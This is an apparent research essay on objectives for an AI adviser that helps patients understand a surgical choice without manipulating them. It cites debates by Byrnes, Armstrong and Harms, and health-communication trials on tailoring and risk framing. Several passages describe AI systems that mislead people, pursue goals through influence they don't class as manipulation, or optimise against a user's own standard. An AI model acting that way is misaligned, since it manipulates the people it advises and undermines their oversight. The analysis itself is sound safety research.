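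One possible replacement is a system that supplies relevant information but has no opinion about what we end up wanting. Byrnes grants that this fits common intuitions about manipulation and has a lot going for it. But he thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to work out important truths, especially about making superintelligent systems safe, and explain them to people. Some of these truths will be new and unintuitive, so the system has to notice where the listener is confused and plan a clearer explanation. Byrnes wants it to act like a "disagreeable nerd" who is determined that people should understand. He expects that a system that didn't care what people believed after the discussion would give careless or incomprehensible explanations.

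A system that plans how to make somebody understand is optimising for a change in the listener's mind. The intended change is to a belief, but Byrnes points out that "beliefs and desires are entangled", so aiming at understanding is close to aiming at the listener's choice.

His point about explanation is hard to answer if the adviser must be strictly outcome-blind, and adopting the comprehension-only objective means accepting it. The entanglement of understanding with desire is a weaker objection to the comprehension-only objective. Learning that an operation often fails will change what most patients want, and any competent teacher foresees this but need not choose the lesson to bring it about. Entanglement is a problem when several explanations produce the same understanding but different desires, because something other than understanding then determines which one the patient gets.

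Byrnes is also worried about systems that have goals of their own alongside a rule against manipulation. He expects such a system to end up pursuing its goals through influence that it doesn't classify as manipulation. He says people who are good at changing what others want do much the same, and call it inspiration or charismatic leadership. An adviser with a sales target and permission to teach could use its lessons to sell. Using the quiz score doesn't create a sales target, but it wouldn't remove one that the clinic had put in the adviser's instructions.

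### Understanding the argument without accepting it

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a system with something close to the comprehension-only objective. It would optimise for people fully understanding the evidence and arguments it has found, but not for what they conclude. If it discovered a powerful argument that some AI was unsafe, it would make sure people understood the argument. If they then dismissed the argument out of prejudice, the system would not try to get around the prejudice.

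The adviser should therefore quiz patients on what the case for waiting is, and never on whether they find it convincing. A patient who can state the case accurately and still wants surgery gets full marks. The drawback is that the adviser must leave some patients with a prejudice that it could have talked them out of.

Another commenter would forbid AI systems to optimise people's beliefs except in certain permitted ways, often myopic ones, which depend on the situation. The comment offers some candidate guidelines:

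- Early on, AI systems may help AI companies to understand the risks.
- A system that helps to develop a model specification, the document that sets out how an AI model should behave, may explain the relevant considerations. It should do so myopically, without regard to what people will then write or do.
- It may sometimes act with later consequences in mind, if it does so openly, without much optimisation, and ideally with arguments that people can follow. If it thinks that the default reading of the specification will turn out badly, it should leave a note saying why, and not frame the discussion so as to get a different text.
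- Later, when people reflect on their values, AI systems might give only myopic guidance on some descriptive claims.

The commenter accepts that these limits would make the help worse in the way Byrnes fears, but thinks that influencing people's beliefs only on the questions they have asked would still do a huge amount of good. The allowance for open notes would suit a clinic, where an adviser that expects a patient to regret the operation could say so and give its reasons, which the patient could discount. The commenter also worries that a system's goals could erode all of these rules, but treats this as a somewhat separate problem. The two problems may be hard to separate in practice, since a system with a goal might also judge whether its own note was open enough.

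Other participants would leave the line between help and manipulation to human judgement. One suggests instructing the system not to do anything its user would consider manipulation, and to report anything borderline. For example, a system that likes pink ponies would announce that it will keep describing futures in ways that make ponies sound wonderful, and the user could then forbid this. A sceptic replies that such a system would optimise against both the user's behaviour and the user's standard. It would end up using influence that the user, once influenced, doesn't consider manipulation, but would if they saw it from outside. A quiz that a third party sets and marks has the advantage of not relying on the listener's own sense of being manipulated.

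### A sincere teacher of something false

A commenter on Byrnes's post observes that the disagreeable nerd is hard to tell apart from a sincere conspiracy theorist. Both notice where the listener is confused, try clearer explanations, and want the listener to see the truth. Someone who believes a falsehood can't tell by introspection which of the two they are. The commenter adds that pressing a point seems more acceptable when the listener has asked about it, or when a mistake would have severe consequences.

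Being right may not give a teacher much of an advantage. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) explains why either truth or falsehood could be more persuasive. True claims have more supporting evidence, which should help a model that argues for them. But an argument can be compelling without evidence, and a model arguing for a falsehood can use whatever sounds best. Research at MIT Media Lab found that deceptive AI explanations can amplify belief in misinformation, and that people who were confident of their own knowledge were in some cases influenced more.

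The third party's answer key gives some protection. An adviser that sincerely believes an operation is harmless gets no reward for teaching this if, according to the key, five patients in a hundred die. But the key will repeat any mistakes its writers make, and it can cover only what they already know. In the case that matters most to Byrnes, the AI system has discovered something that nobody else understands, so nobody can write the questions. Observation could replace the key in some of these cases. Listeners would use the new explanation to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, and their answers would be graded against those results. This would work for a claim about how a drug behaves, but hardly for a strategic or moral argument.

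### More accurate beliefs, unchanged values

Stuart Armstrong made a related proposal in *Oracle AI*, a short post about question-answering systems. He wrote that if we could ever define the difference between human beliefs and human values, we could require an oracle to make people's beliefs about a question as accurate as possible while keeping their values fixed, or nearly so. He had in mind a confined system that answers a single question, and he expected it to need many other constraints.

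In the comments, Armstrong explains that an oracle may mislead people to achieve its goals. If its designers require only strict accuracy, the answer may be useless, such as a list of the positions of atoms. If they measure how people react to the answer, they invite manipulation. The proposal is to measure only how accurate people's resulting beliefs are, which would define a good answer without rewarding the oracle for changing what people care about.

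Armstrong therefore suspects that beliefs and values will not be easy to distinguish. His commenters give further reasons. One compares beliefs to a person's map and values to what the person wants the territory to be like, but doubts that values are stable enough to hold fixed. Another doubts that the brain contains anything like a function that assigns a number to each state of the world, but accepts that many preferences are steady from day to day.

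Max Harms defends a similar distinction. As a stopgap, he proposed penalising an AI system for changing a person's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied that most facts change only plans. If an AI system tells him that a shop is closed, he stops driving there but wants the same things as before. If it tells him intense stories about the suffering of pigs, it may change how much he cares about pigs, which is the kind of change the penalty should prevent. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he still has no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of system he studies.

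Unlike a blocked path, a penalty for changing a patient's values gives the adviser a reason to steer the patient towards keeping their old values. The adviser might avoid describing life after an operation, because the description could make the patient care more about independence. Harms notes in a footnote that the system could even tell him the stories about pigs after all, if something else was pulling his values away from where they would have been without it.

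### How much tailoring helps people understand

Fitting an explanation to the listener is worthwhile only if it improves understanding. The best-known figures measure changes in behaviour instead. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies of printed health messages with 58,454 participants and found a correlation of 0.074 between tailoring and behaviour change. If half of all the participants had changed their behaviour, that would correspond to roughly 54 per cent with tailored messages and 46 per cent without. Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010) later pooled 88 studies of computer-tailored advice. According to the summary in *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*, 56 per cent of the people who received such advice went for regular mammograms, compared with 50 per cent of the control groups. These studies count a message as successful when people do what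 its writers wanted, a result that a comprehension-only adviser has to ignore.

A review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane comes closer to measuring understanding. *Personalised risk communication for informed decision making about taking screening tests* covers 41 trials with 28,700 participants. Some participants received an estimate of their own risk of disease, while others received general information.

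| Outcome | Trials | Result with personal risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choice | 3 | 45.2%, against 20.2% with general information |
| Knowledge | 9 | Higher in all nine |
| Accuracy of perceived risk | 3 | A trend towards more accuracy, from poor evidence |
| Anxiety | 6 | No significant change in four |
| Having the test | 12 | Odds about 15% higher, from weak evidence |

The gain in informed choice is large, although its size varied between the three trials. But a strictly outcome-blind adviser could have produced it, because an adviser can tell patients their own risk of cancer without predicting how they will react. These trials therefore provide little evidence about the value of predicting which explanation a particular person will understand.

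Some older evidence concerns the form of the message as well as its facts. *How effective is tailored print communication?* found that people remembered tailored print better, read more of it and thought it more relevant or more credible. Greater credibility has a drawback in an adviser that may be wrong, because people may believe its mistakes. All of these messages were fixed before anyone read them, whereas an AI tutor can respond to a patient's mistakes. The tutor could plausibly do a good deal better, but we can't estimate how much better from studies of leaflets.

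The same literature gives some hope that understanding can improve without changing the choice. *Decision Support and the Effectiveness of Web-based Delivery and Information Tailoring* cites a review of two trials in which tailored information improved people's knowledge about cancer, with no evidence that it changed how many went for bowel screening. Even if the total stayed the same, some people may have changed their minds in each direction. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* describes the effects of tailoring on health decisions as mixed, and cites another review in which information tailored to people's risk factors improved their knowledge but also raised the risk they perceived.

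### Equal understanding, different choices

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* shows that equally well-understood messages can lead to different decisions, so an objective that rewards only comprehension may still let the adviser influence the choice. Suppose that 10 per cent of untreated people break a hip within three years, compared with 5 per cent of those who take a drug. An adviser can say that the drug cuts the risk by 50 per cent (the relative reduction) or by 5 percentage points (the absolute reduction), or that 20 people have to take it for one to avoid a fracture (the number needed to treat).

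The review covers 35 studies of such differences. It reports results in standard deviations, and a positive number below favours the format named first.

| Comparison | Understanding | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Relative v. absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.05 |

People understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but the relative figure persuaded them much more. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means the typical reader of the relative figure was more persuaded than about three quarters of those who read the absolute one. An adviser scored on comprehension alone would have no reason to prefer one over the other. If it could choose only between the relative reduction and the number needed to treat, it would pick the relative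 reduction because people understand it better. It would then persuade more of them to take the drug without aiming to.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first difference in understanding runs from −0.39 to 0.43, so one of the two formats may be clearer than the other. None of the comparisons measured what people did afterwards. Cochrane rated the overall evidence as moderate and found no differences between health professionals and consumers.

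How well people "understand" a format also depends on the questions they are asked. Someone who has read only that a drug halves the risk can't say how many people in a hundred it helps, because falls from 10 to 5 and from 2 to 1 are both halvings. If the quiz includes that question, people given only the relative figure can't answer it, and the tie disappears. Cochrane similarly argues against giving relative figures alone, because they don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms.

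### Whoever sets the questions

The choice of quiz questions affects the decision even when every explanation is clear. Suppose five facts favour surgery and five favour waiting, and a patient has time to learn only five of the ten. If the quiz covers four facts for surgery and one for waiting, the adviser will teach those five. If each fact moves the chance of choosing surgery by 5 percentage points in the direction it favours, the surgery rate rises from 50 to 65 per cent, although the adviser has no interest in the outcome and every patient passes the quiz.

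There are 252 ways to pick five facts out of ten, so picking them takes about 8 bits of selection, compared with 2 bits for picking one of the four summaries. A clinic that wrote the quiz would have more room to steer its patients than one that wrote the summaries. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this, because an adviser will learn from its scores which topics come up.

The third party could include equal numbers of questions for and against surgery, or have surgeons write half of them and physicians who favour waiting write the rest. But if surgery is clearly better for a certain kind of patient, a balanced quiz will make the decision look closer than it is. The third party could avoid sorting the facts into those for and against surgery by asking what happens to patients under each option, over the same period and for the same kinds of outcome. Somebody would still have to decide whether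 to ask as many questions about a long recovery as about the chance of dying.

### Drawing among equally clear explanations

The adviser can forecast the listener's score on a comprehension quiz for each explanation, keep the explanations within a small margin of the best score, and pick one of them at random. Forecasting comprehension does what Byrnes wants, and the random choice ensures that the adviser doesn't break ties by forecasting the listener's decision.

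Suppose the quiz in the patient example is so easy that word-readers score equally well after the prose and either of the two framed summaries. Number-readers still score highest after the table, so they always get the table.

| Word-readers get | Surgery, all patients | Choosing rightly, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| The survival frame, out of habit | 65% | 77.5% |
| A random draw from the three | 50% | 80.8% |
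| The prose, because a better quiz favours it | 50% | 87.5% |

The draw removes the lean towards surgery, but it does slightly worse than sending the prose to everyone, which gives 82.5 per cent. Two of the three tied summaries mislead word-readers, and the draw selects one of those two thirds of the time. If the quiz also included a question on the chance of dying under each option, readers of the survival frame would have to work out the answer. Presumably enough of them would get it wrong that the prose would score highest, and the adviser would no longer need the draw. So the third party should look for a question that separates the tied explanations before using a draw. For example, a question about how many people in a hundred benefit would separate an explanation that gives the relative reduction from one that gives the absolute reduction.

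The margin matters too, because quiz scores are noisy. If 200 test readers try each version and about 85 per cent pass, a gap of less than about 7 points between two versions could easily be due to chance. A 7-point margin will let some worse explanations into the draw. But without a margin, every patient gets the version that scored highest, perhaps only by chance, and a clinic could repeat the test until the survival frame scored highest.
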